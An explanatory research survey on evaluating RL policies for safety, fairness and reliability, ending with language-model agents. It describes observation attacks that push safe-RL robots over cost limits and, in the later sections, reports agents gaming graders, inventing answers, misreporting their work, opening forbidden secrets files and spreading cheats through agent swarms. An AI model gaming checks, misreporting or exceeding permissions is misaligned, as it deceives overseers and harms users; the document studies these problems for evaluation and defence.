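Some kinds of fairness could fit the same framework. An evaluator could give two copies of a lending policy applicants who differ only in gender, and try to prove that the decisions always match. This is a property of a single decision over a region of inputs, and one such pair of applicants with different decisions would disprove it.

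The group return gap is harder to verify because it compares averages over many people and steps. No single episode can disprove a claim that the gap is small. A proof would need bounds on each group's average return, which require a model of who applies and how each decision changes their later circumstances. Marzari and colleagues list no tool for this.

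## Testing safety and fairness under perturbation

An evaluator who counts a delivery robot's collisions only with clean sensors, and measures only its return with noisy ones, could miss that it hits people whenever its sensors are noisy. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) describes a similar gap in research, where work on robustness typically ignores constraints and work on constraints often assumes that the environment stays the same.

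### How a small sensor error can break a cost budget

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that the highest-reward policy within a cost budget can be especially vulnerable to perturbations that make it exceed the budget. Their argument applies to tasks with "tempting" policies, which exceed the budget but earn more reward than any policy within it.

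In the delivery example from the first section, the busy corridor brings a return of 50 and two bumps per episode, and the empty route brings 40 and no bumps. Suppose the budget allows an average of half a bump per episode. A robot that takes the corridor in a quarter of its episodes uses the whole budget and has an average return of 42.5. If policies can mix routes in this way, any policy below the limit could raise its return by taking the corridor slightly more often. The best policy within the budget therefore uses all of it, and any error that raises its average number of bumps takes it over the limit.

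An attacker does not even need to aim at the cost. Let $\nu(s)$ be the false observation that the attacker shows the policy in state $s$. The best policy $\pi^*$ combined with these false observations, written $\pi^* \circ \nu$, behaves like some other policy that sees the true states. No policy within the budget $\kappa$ earns more than $\pi^*$, so

$$J(\pi^* \circ \nu) > J(\pi^*) \;\Rightarrow\; J_c(\pi^* \circ \nu) > \kappa$$

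If false observations raise the return of the best policy, they must also push its cost over the budget. An operator who monitors only the return would see an improvement and have no reason to stop the robot.

To carry out this attack, Liu and colleagues choose the observation within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true state that leads to the highest estimated return:

$$\nu(s) = \arg\max_{\tilde{s}:\, \|\tilde{s} - s\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})}\left[Q(s, a)\right]$$

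Here $Q(s, a)$ is the estimated future return after action $a$ in the true state $s$. A second attack uses estimated future cost instead.

### What the attacks did to trained policies

The proof covers only the best possible policy. A trained policy is usually worse, so a false observation could correct a mistake and raise its return without raising its cost. Liu and colleagues therefore tested the attacks on policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian, which penalizes cost above a budget. A simulated car, drone and four-legged robot moved between two boundaries under a speed limit or in a circle without leaving a safe zone. The attacks could change each component of the observation by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other two. The table shows the effect of the reward-raising attack, averaged over five training runs with 50 test episodes each.

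| Task | Return before | Return under attack | Cost before | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 |
| Drone, running | 346 | 359 | 0.0 | 79 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 |
| Car, circling | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Drone, circling | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 |
| Four-legged robot, circling | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 |

Cost rose in all six tasks, and return also rose in four of them. In the other two, return fell by 34% and 83%, which an operator would probably have noticed. The running car's cost under attack hardly varied between episodes, which suggests that the car broke a limit for most of each run. It may have learned to drive just below the speed limit, where a small error can take it over.

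The results depended heavily on the attack. An older method picks the observation that changes the policy's actions most. It lowered returns but often failed to raise costs, because a robot that performs badly may stay away from danger. An improved version that interfered only in risky states raised the running car's cost to just 3.7.

The stronger attacks do not reliably find the worst case either. In the running task with the four-legged robot, the reward-raising attack caused a cost of 121 and the cost-raising attack only 66, although a perfect cost-raising attack would by definition cause at least as much cost as any other attack of the same size. Both attacks rely on learned estimates of what will happen next, which can be wrong.

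### Defenses and later attacks

A defense that preserves return may not improve safety. Liu and colleagues adapted an existing method that trains a policy to act similarly when its observations change slightly. In the running task, the four-legged robot trained this way had a return of 700 and a cost of 0.7. Under the reward-raising attack, its return was 724 but its cost was 123, an increase that a robustness test measuring only return would have missed.

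Training against the reward-raising attack worked better. The resulting policies had average costs below 7 under both new attacks in all six tasks, but their returns without an attack were 11% to 49% lower than those of ordinary PPO-Lagrangian policies. The tests used the same kinds of attack and the same $\epsilon$ as the training, and the Go experiments showed that resistance to known attacks is weak evidence of resistance to unfamiliar ones.

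Liu's team also proved an upper limit on the cost an attack can cause. This limit depends on $\epsilon$ and on $L$, a measure of how quickly the policy's action probabilities change with the observation. It correctly implies that smoother policies are harder to attack, but it is often too loose to certify a policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the limit exceeds 20,000, although the total discounted cost can never exceed 100.

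The 2022 attacks require access to the policy's network. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack that does not, so keeping the network secret is not a sufficient defense. The attacker uses recordings of a safe expert and practice in the task environment to build a model of the robot's dynamics, an estimate of the safety constraint and a substitute for the policy.

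Research on defenses has been slower to address safety constraints. *TCRL* (2026) reports that existing robust methods for constrained policies mainly protect the reward. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) considers outside actors who influence what happens next rather than what the agent observes. Its algorithm aims to satisfy the safety constraint even when these actors behave as harmfully as possible.

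### Safe-learning algorithms in Robust-Gymnasium

Gu and colleagues included nine tasks with safety limits in Robust-Gymnasium and tested two safe-learning algorithms, CRPO and PCRPO, on a two-legged walking robot. They added normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.3, to either the robot's actions or the cost signal. CRPO's performance fell quickly, but PCRPO performed better with noise than without it, so the researchers suggested that some noise during training may help. In a further test with noisy observations, both algorithms earned lower returns.

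The noise was present during training, as in the benchmark's tests of robust algorithms. Gu's team also presents the results only as curves for a single task, without a table of how often or how far the robot exceeded its limit. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a policy that is safe when training ends will stay safe under new conditions.

### A joint test of success and safety

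*CORE-RL*, published in October 2026, describes a test for finished policies that a buyer cannot inspect. For example, a telecom operator may receive antenna control software from several vendors as sealed programs. The operator can send each program observations and receive actions, but has no access to its neural network or reward function.

An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses the goal or exceeds a per-episode cost limit $\ell$:

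$$F = \mathbf{1}[\text{goal missed}] \,\lor\, \mathbf{1}[C > \ell]$$

The symbol $\lor$ means "or", so an episode with both problems still counts as one failure. This definition counts failures by both the idle robot, which never exceeds the limit, and the reckless robot, which always reaches its goal.

The researchers trained one policy with each of four algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In SafetyAnt, a four-legged robot has to run within a speed limit. In SafetyCar and SafetyPointGoal, a robot has to reach goals without spending too long in hazards. The algorithms were PPO and TRPO, which ignore cost, and their Lagrangian versions, which penalize it. Each policy ran for 10,000 episodes per condition with a cost limit of 100. A policy passed if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate was at most 5%, with 90% confidence across all the conditions in a set.

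Without noise, only TRPO-Lagrangian passed, with bounds of 1.0% in SafetyAnt and 3.3% in SafetyPointGoal. It narrowly failed in SafetyCar:

| Policy in SafetyCar | Goal missed | Cost over limit | Either | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% |
| TRPO | 0.0% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 20.6% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% |

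In SafetyCar, TRPO-Lagrangian would have passed separate tests of task success and cost, with upper bounds of 2.0% on the rate of missed goals and 3.4% on the rate of excess cost. But it missed the goal and exceeded the cost limit in almost entirely different episodes, so its overall failure rate was nearly the sum of the two. With a separate limit of 5% on each, a policy that fails in nearly 10% of episodes could pass. Of the 12 combinations of policy and task, nine would pass a test of task success alone and five would pass a test of cost alone, but only two passed the joint test.

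### When noise makes a policy look safer

The joint criterion matters even more under perturbation. The next table shows how PPO performed in SafetyCar when the researchers added noise to its observations or changed the layout of the course. The percentages in the first column are noise levels relative to each observation's range.

| Condition | Goal missed | Cost over limit | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
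| Nominal | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Normally distributed noise, 5% | 70.1% | 14.6% | 74.5% |
| Normally distributed noise, 10% | 80.7% | 13.8% | 83.7% |
| Mildly changed layout | 0.0% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Mildly changed layout and uniform noise, 5% | 62.2% | 14.1% | 69.9% |

With 5% noise, the car failed to reach its goal in 70% of episodes, but the share of episodes over the cost limit fell from 19.5% to 14.6%. If we measured only violations, we would wrongly conclude that noise made the car safer. In the new layout, the car always reached its goal but exceeded the cost limit in 91% of episodes, a problem we would miss if we measured only task success. Adding noise to the new layout reduced that share to 14%, probably because a lost car spends less time in the hazards on the way to its goal.

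The same change of layout can cause different failures in different policies. In the mildly changed layout, PPO-Lagrangian's violations fell from 3.7% to 1.5%, but its missed goals rose from 10% to 62%. The labels "mild" and "hard" also did not reliably indicate the amount of harm, since PPO exceeded the cost limit less often in the hard layout (68% of episodes) than in the mild one.

The clearest case is SafetyAnt, where 5% observation noise reduced TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost from 30 to 3 without causing any violations. But the policy failed its task in 92% of episodes, and its average return fell from 2,863 to −52. The robot could barely run, so it had less chance to break the speed limit.

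### Mapping where a policy passes

An evaluator can test a policy at a range of noise levels and mark those at which it passes. *CORE-RL* calls these levels the operational design domain. In SafetyPointGoal, TRPO-Lagrangian passed with action noise of up to 10%, where the upper bound on its failure rate was about 3.4%. With normally distributed observation noise of 5%, the bound rose to 40%. A buyer could therefore consider this policy for a system with imprecise motors, but only if its sensors are accurate.

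The edge of such a region is less certain than it looks on a map. In SafetyCar, TRPO-Lagrangian failed without noise (a bound of 5.10%) but passed with action noise of 5% and 10% (bounds of 4.93% and 4.84%). The failure rates behind these bounds have a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers' discussion also describes this policy as unreliable when its commands arrive late, but in their detailed results it passed in seven of nine settings with a delay and in none of the three without one.

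The test with adversarial noise is hard to interpret. PPO in SafetyCar missed no goals when an attacker could change observations by up to 6%, but missed 59% of goals with uniform random noise of 5%. If both noise levels used the same scale, the attacker could have caused as many misses by copying the random noise, so the attack must have been far from the worst case. If the scales differed, the noise levels are not comparable.

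Passing also depends on a generous cost limit of 100 per episode, which is four times the usual Safety Gym budget, although that budget applies to the average cost. Without noise, TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost was 29 to 30 in all three tasks, above the budget of 25 used in its training. In SafetyAnt, its upper bound averaged 3% across nine conditions of adversarial noise, but would have averaged 38% with a limit of 50 and 80% with a limit of 25.

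The researchers trained each algorithm with only one random seed, so the results describe 12 particular policies. Another run of TRPO-Lagrangian might produce a policy that fails everywhere.

The bounds on return are often too loose to be useful. They come from Hoeffding's inequality with a range of 20,000 points, which gives a margin of 300 points even after 10,000 episodes. In SafetyPointGoal with 5% action noise, PPO's average return was 26, but its lower bound was −274. In SafetyAnt, TRPO-Lagrangian's average return was 2,863, so its lower bound of 2,563 was still informative.

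The joint failure rate counts a robot that stops short of its goal the same as one that causes damage. Publishing the two components next to the joint rate, as the *CORE-RL* tables do, lets a buyer tell these two kinds of failure apart.

### Whether a fair policy stays fair

The same problem arises for fairness, which *CORE-RL* does not measure. A policy with a small gap in return between groups may have a large one after the population changes, even if the policy stays the same.

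*Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) identifies three sources of differences in return between groups: how much reward each group receives, how the policy treats each group, and how often each group is in each state. Keeping the policy fixed controls only the second. Suppose a policy yields a return of 10 for people with steady jobs and 4 for everyone else. If 60% of Group A and 50% of Group B have steady jobs, the groups average 7.6 and 7.0, a gap of 0.6. If a factory closes and only 20% of Group B still have steady jobs, Group B's average falls to 5.2 and the gap grows to 2.4.

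If an evaluator can put an upper limit on how much the population will change, they can calculate how much worse a fairness measure could become. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) derives such limits for several fairness measures, including demographic parity. The paper compares the demographic parity limit with a simulation in which a behavior becomes more common in a group when it is more rewarding than the alternatives. The limit was close to the simulated result when the two groups' acceptance rates moved in opposite directions, but it overestimated the change when they moved together. If both rates fall by 10 percentage points, the gap between them stays the same, but a limit that ignores direction has to allow for a change of 20 points.

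*What Hides behind Unfairness?* (2024) reports experiments with reinforcement learning in two versions of a lending simulation. In one version, the same decision has the same consequences for both groups. An algorithm designed to equalize decisions did so, but the groups' circumstances diverged because they started from different positions and chance affected them differently. In the other version, consequences differ by group, and the same algorithm produced the largest gap in well-being of those tested. These results show that an algorithm's fairness depends on the environment. But each algorithm was evaluated in the same version it learned in, so the results do not show how a trained policy would respond to a switch between versions.

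People can also leave a system that serves them badly. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, the balance between groups of users shifts faster when users' characteristics respond to decisions than when they stay fixed. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes related studies in which participation depends on acceptance rates or prediction accuracy. One of them, by Xie and Zhang, examines how long-term disparity can arise even when a model satisfies a fairness constraint at every update. If the people a policy serves worst have left, the gap among those who remain may look small, so an evaluator should also report how many people from each group remain.

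False feedback can undermine fairness during learning. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) studies agents whose decisions don't affect later situations. In one experiment, an attacker could make five of ten options look worse than they were. Over 10,000 decisions, a fair learner without protection against the attack made many more unfair decisions than one designed to be fair and robust. Like the tests in Robust-Gymnasium, this experiment measures learning under disturbance.

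Most evidence about noise in a trained model comes from classifiers, which assign labels to inputs such as images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reports that fairness methods can give small groups more influence on a classifier but also make those groups more vulnerable to attack. One reason is that these methods can move examples closer to the boundary between two labels, where a small change reverses the decision. Similarly, a small change can push a policy that is near its cost limit over that limit. Training a classifier to resist attacks can also widen the differences in its performance between classes. *FairSAM* (2025) adds that classifiers are less robust on images from some groups than others, and that few methods address fairness under ordinary image damage. Reinforcement learning policies use similar networks, so similar effects are plausible, but classifier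 experiments cannot show how large they would be.

A direct test would measure the group return gap at each perturbation size $\delta$. Suppose both groups have a return of 50 without noise, and noise reduces Group A's return to 45 and Group B's to 30. A robustness test would detect that the average return falls by a quarter, but only a comparison by group would show that four fifths of the loss falls on Group B. The evaluator should publish both returns as well as the gap, because noise that reduced both returns to zero would leave no gap.

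### Who bears the violations

Cost can be unequal even when return is not. Let $g_t$ equal 1 if the person harmed at step $t$ belongs to group $g$, and 0 otherwise. The expected cost to that group is

$$J_c^{g}(\pi, \delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c(s_t, a_t)\, g_t\right]$$

To compare groups fairly, the evaluator has to divide this by each group's exposure, such as its number of members or the number of trips through its neighborhood. Suppose a delivery robot makes 80% of its trips in one district, where it hits someone on 1% of trips, and 20% in another, where it hits someone on 11%. The overall rate is 3%, which would meet a limit of 5%, but the rate in the second district is more than twice that limit.

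Averages can also hide how harm is distributed. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) compares four training methods in a simulated world where an agent can earn more by killing harmless creatures or taking too many resources. All four had the same trade-off between average return and average violations, and each lost about 16% of its return when violations fell to near zero. The paper therefore compares how violations were spread across episodes. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers harm to individuals, which a policy can cause while improving the average. Neither approach shows whether the harm falls mostly on one group.

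Research on self-driving cars comes closer because it compares the risks to different road users. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) combines the average risk to everyone with a penalty for unequal risks. Suppose one maneuver exposes a cyclist to a risk of 3 in 10,000 and two drivers to none, while another exposes all three people to a risk of 1.1 in 10,000 each. The first has the lower average, but the penalty can make the second preferable. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the same two principles in the cost function of a reinforcement learning agent and contrasts them with a selfish mode that considers only the risk to the agent's own car.

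*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) found in simulations that when a car's planning program took account of every road user's risk, the distribution of risk changed and the total fell. Considering everyone's risk matters because the same collision can be minor for a truck driver and fatal for someone in a small car. These studies compare individual road users within a traffic scene, so they do not establish whether, for example, pedestrians in poorer districts face more danger over a year of driving.

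*Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Care Management* (2025) compares harm between demographic groups under policies for managing the care of patients in Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The policies choose only among decisions that a safety screen allows, and the researchers report harm and the screen's coverage by age, race and sex. For racial groups, harm stayed within the chosen caps and coverage was close to complete. The confidence intervals for different groups' estimated values overlapped, which is compatible with equal treatment but does not prove it. The estimates come from past records, and the researchers did not test whether they would hold if the patient population changed.

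No published study seems to perturb a trained reinforcement learning policy and then compare its violation rates between demographic groups. The main obstacle is that standard safety simulators contain hazards, vases and pillars but no groups of people. Someone would have to model how groups differ in where they live, how they move and how well the sensors detect them, and the measured inequality would depend on those assumptions. The number of test episodes is a smaller obstacle. With four groups and nine noise conditions, showing a violation rate of at most 1% in every combination takes 36 tests of 299 violation-free episodes each. The total of 10,764 episodes is little more than *CORE-RL* uses for one policy in a single condition.

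## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's database. It reads a task, writes a command, reads the result, and continues this way until it marks the task as finished or time runs out. Developers first train the model to predict text, and many then use reinforcement learning to make it better at completing tasks. An episode is one attempt at a task, and the return is usually a score given at the end.

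### Text, tools and automatic checkers

In a survey, Qi and colleagues model such an agent with a partially observed MDP, in which the agent receives observations instead of the state itself. When an agent handles refunds for an airline, for example, the state includes every booking in the database and what the customer really wants, but the agent sees only the conversation and the results of its own queries. Nobody can list all the states, or all the actions, because an action can be any piece of text.

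The reward often comes from an automatic checker, which compares the agent's answer with a known solution or runs tests on its code. A checker can accept wrong answers, for example when code passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze how such mistakes affect training. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the checker accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker accepts every correct answer, the share of correct answers is

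$$p\,(1 - q)$$

Training raises $p$, but $q$ can rise too. If $p$ goes from 50% to 80% while $q$ goes from 10% to 50%, the average reward rises by more than half, but the share of correct answers falls from 45% to 40%.

Moya and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from the training record alone whether the checker has accepted wrong answers, even if the record contains every prompt, answer and verdict. Training depends only on the checker's verdicts, so it would produce the same record if every accepted answer were correct. The proof assumes that nobody has other information about correctness, so it does not rule out that a person who knows the subject could detect wrong answers by reading them. In an experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell. The researchers reversed this trend by auditing some answers and using the results in training.

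### Which earlier measures still apply

Measures that need only a record of each episode, such as the average cost, the violation rate, the group return gap and the confidence bounds, apply unchanged to language-model agents. The evaluator still has to define which events are unsafe, such as deleting a file without permission or refunding the wrong amount.

Robustness tests for language-model agents need different perturbations from those used for agents that act on sensor readings. An evaluator can limit sensor noise to 0.05 per reading, but has no comparable unit for measuring how far a reworded instruction is from the original. Evaluators therefore test a sample of rewordings, changed data formats and tool failures, which does not show how badly the agent could perform in the worst case. Formal proofs of robustness are mostly infeasible because verifying transformers remains an open problem.

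Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that test results support a claim only about the exact configuration tested. If a company changes the prompt, the model or a tool, it has to retest whatever the change affects. They also want evaluators to record exposure, such as the number of tool calls, because a failure rate can't be calculated without it. Exposure matters most in long tasks, where the small risks of many calls add up.

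### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics in four groups. Each metric ranges from 0 to 1, and higher values are better.

| Group | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action types | Whether repeated runs use the same mix of actions |
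| | Action order | Whether repeated runs take actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and other resource use vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of accuracy retained when tools fail |
| | Environment | Share retained when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Wording | Share retained when the instructions are rephrased |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
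| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| | Brier score | How close each stated confidence is to the actual outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Outcome consistency is an average over tasks. If the agent succeeds in a share $u$ of its runs on a task, that task contributes

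$$1 - 4u\,(1 - u)$$

With five runs, a task contributes 1 if the agent succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. As with dispersion across runs, an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. Five runs are also so few that an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is 0.

Each robustness metric is the fraction retained, as defined in the section on robustness, capped at 1. For predictability, the agent rates its own confidence after each task. The Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, is not quite independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics that way. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence scores 0.91, while one that succeeds half the time and always states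 50% scores 0.75, although both are perfectly calibrated.

The safety score combines how often violations happen with how bad they are:

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

A language model judges whether each task contains a violation. Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and only the worst violation in a task counts. If 4% of an agent's tasks contain a violation and the average severity in those tasks is 0.5, the safety score is 0.98.

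The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out and treat it as a hard constraint, because serious violations are rare and an average would hide them.

### Reliability has risen less than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used the 26 of its 50 airline tasks in which an earlier audit had found no errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the random choice of words, so the remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding in the hardware.

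Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often solved a task in some runs but not in others. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

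Most agents handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where users still could not rely on an agent's confidence to tell good answers from bad ones. The newest models also committed fewer violations. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

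These results come from two benchmarks, each with one way of connecting the models to tools. Turning off random word choice may also make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

The study does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The 15 models differ in size, data and training methods, and their developers do not publish versions that differ only in reinforcement learning. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable, but they also differ in other ways. A direct test would compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, as Çağatan and Zhao did with the gridworlds.

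### When the score itself is wrong

Most of these metrics are based on a benchmark's success scores, which reward hacking can make wrong. An agent that finds the answer key in every run would appear accurate, consistent and robust to rewording without ever doing the task.

Agents can cheat by solving a task with information they were not meant to have, which NIST, the US standards agency, calls "solution contamination". They can also tamper with tests or break a rule that the grader does not check. Evaluators usually look for cheating by having people or language models read the transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model and treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the model may miss cases.

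*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without relying on a reader. This makes detection reliable, but only for the planted loopholes.

### How many recorded passes hold up

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, published in October, describe four checks on scores that a benchmark has already recorded:

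- **Re-grading:** run the benchmark's own grader again on the saved output and see whether the pass holds.
- **Source of the answer:** trace each value in the answer to a computation or an input. A correct value with no such source suggests that the agent copied or invented it.
- **Honest report:** compare the agent's final message with what happened.
- **Repetition:** run the task five times and see whether the result stays the same.

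The researchers applied the checks to five agents on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and to public leaderboard runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The table shows how many recorded passes failed each check. A pass can fail more than one check.

| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Failed re-grading | 34 | 24 |
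| Failed source of the answer | 31 | 19 |
| Failed honest report | 7 | 12 |
| Failed repetition | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

Agents did not necessarily cheat in the other 77% of passes on Agents' Last Exam. A pass also fails if the grader cannot run offline, though excluding those cases raises the share of passes that meet every check only from 23% to 25.7%. The repetition check would also reject many passes achieved without cheating by an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs, because it has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

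Luck and cheating also affect a benchmark's average differently. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated the tasks, unstable passes tended to get worse and unstable failures to get better, so the average score barely moved. A benchmark's average can therefore be about right even if many passes were lucky. Cheating raises the average, and repeating the test does not correct the error, because the agent can cheat again.

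The check on the source of answers would usually miss an agent that invents a number and prints it with a short program. To test the check, the researchers inserted the correct answer into runs that had previously come out clean. The check flagged 36 of 38 runs in which the value had no source, but only 2 of 45 in which the agent's code wrote the value. However, the researchers also read all 63 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol that the check had flagged as gamed, and agreed with every verdict.

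The repetition check is uncertain. Sonnet's result changed on 25% of 87 tasks in one set of repeats, and on 46% of a 50-task subset in another.

### Rewards from a signed record

The trust layer relies partly on the agent's transcript. Ghosh (2026), in *Signed RL Environments*, published in November, proposes computing the reward only from evidence that the agent cannot alter. An episode works as follows:

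1. The agent can act only through recorded channels. Its commands go through a control program, and its network requests go to a gateway that forwards nothing to the outside.
2. A separate program, which the agent cannot reach, adds a cryptographic signature to each command and request before it takes effect. Any later change to the record would invalidate the signature.
3. The operating system reports every opening of a forbidden file, however the agent opened it, and the separate program signs these reports too.
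4. After the episode, a grader without network access reads the signed record and the final state. The reward is 1 if the agent met every requirement and 0 otherwise.

Before releasing a task, Ghosh also checks that its grader gives honest solutions a score of 1 and scripted cheats a score of 0. The three released tasks come with 40 such cheats, including a fake test program that always reports success. This testing exposed flaws, including a grader that initially gave full marks to a script that stored a secret key backwards to avoid detection.

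In one task, the agent has to replace a leaked key in a simulated cloud service without opening a file that holds other services' secrets. Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 attempted it eight times each and opened the file in 11 of 24 episodes (Haiku in seven, Sonnet in three and Opus in one). They usually did so while searching the whole project for leftover copies of the leaked key. A grader that checked only the final state would not have detected this.

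Ghosh then added a paragraph to the instructions, repeating the rule and explaining that a search also counts as opening the file. No agent opened the file in the next 24 episodes. Some agents in the original test had hidden the file from their search results, so they may have understood "do not open" as "do not display". The failure looks more like a misunderstood limit than an attempt to earn reward dishonestly. It is still a safety violation, because the agent opened secrets it had no permission to read.

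Ghosh tested existing models and did not train any on these rewards. In 127 episodes on eight tasks, Opus 5.5 took no shortcut that the graders rewarded. Ghosh warns that a policy trained against the graders might still find one.

### How often current agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, compares 20 models on ordinary tasks that offer a chance to cheat. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker's front page gives these rates for the models with the newest reports:

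| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had a cheating rate of 62.8% and that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but the average doesn't show which scenarios the cheating occurs in. A rate of 8% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two of the 25 and never in the others. In the second case, the average would understate the risk for a company whose work resembles those two scenarios.

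Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a large file that another team was still using, which is closer to a safety violation than to fooling a grader. Gray Swan's rates are therefore not comparable with those of Sediqin and colleagues, who looked for answers without a source and found them in half of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on Agents' Last Exam.

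A low rate of reward hacking among single agents may not hold for teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Because one cheat can cause many more, confidence bounds that assume independent episodes would be far too narrow for such a network.

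### Trustworthiness of the whole system

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, argue that evaluators should assess the whole deployed system, including the model, its instructions, its tools and any safeguards. They define its trustworthiness by five properties:

- **Reliability:** it completes legitimate tasks correctly and does not refuse harmless requests.
- **Robustness:** it keeps to its task despite faulty data or malicious instructions hidden in documents.
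- **Safety:** it stays within its permissions and asks for confirmation before risky actions.
- **Social-ethical alignment:** it acts fairly, does not manipulate people and protects sensitive information about others, even under pressure.
- **Operational integrity:** it copes with failing tools and limited budgets and leaves a record that others can check.

The definition also requires testing on situations that represent actual use, with extra weight on those where failure would be serious. Qi and colleagues keep the five scores separate unless there is a reason to weight them for a particular use.

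The study tested 13 systems on 100 invented scenarios with simulated tools for searching, reading and writing files, querying a database and sending messages. Each score is the share of scenarios without a violation. Most systems scored close to 1 on reliability and operational integrity, but the median score was 0.39 for social-ethical alignment and 0.23 for safety. These medians are from the published table; the text gives 0.18 for safety.

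Two safeguards then improved every system. One marked all tool outputs as untrusted data, and the other required confirmation before risky actions. The researchers measured the severity of failed scenarios as a share of the total severity of all scenarios. For gpt-oss-120B, this share fell from 48% to zero without any change to the model. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 46% to 44%, because most of its failures came from harmful user requests, which these safeguards do not address well.

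### Fairness in what agents do

A model can write impartially about two groups and still treat them differently when it issues refunds or screens applications. Tests of its text would not reveal this. The social-ethical scenarios in *Beyond Benchmark Islands* come closer to doing so because they record actions. In one, a user asks the agent to help filter people by whether they have children in school, falsely claiming that it did so last week. The agent fails if it complies with this discriminatory request.

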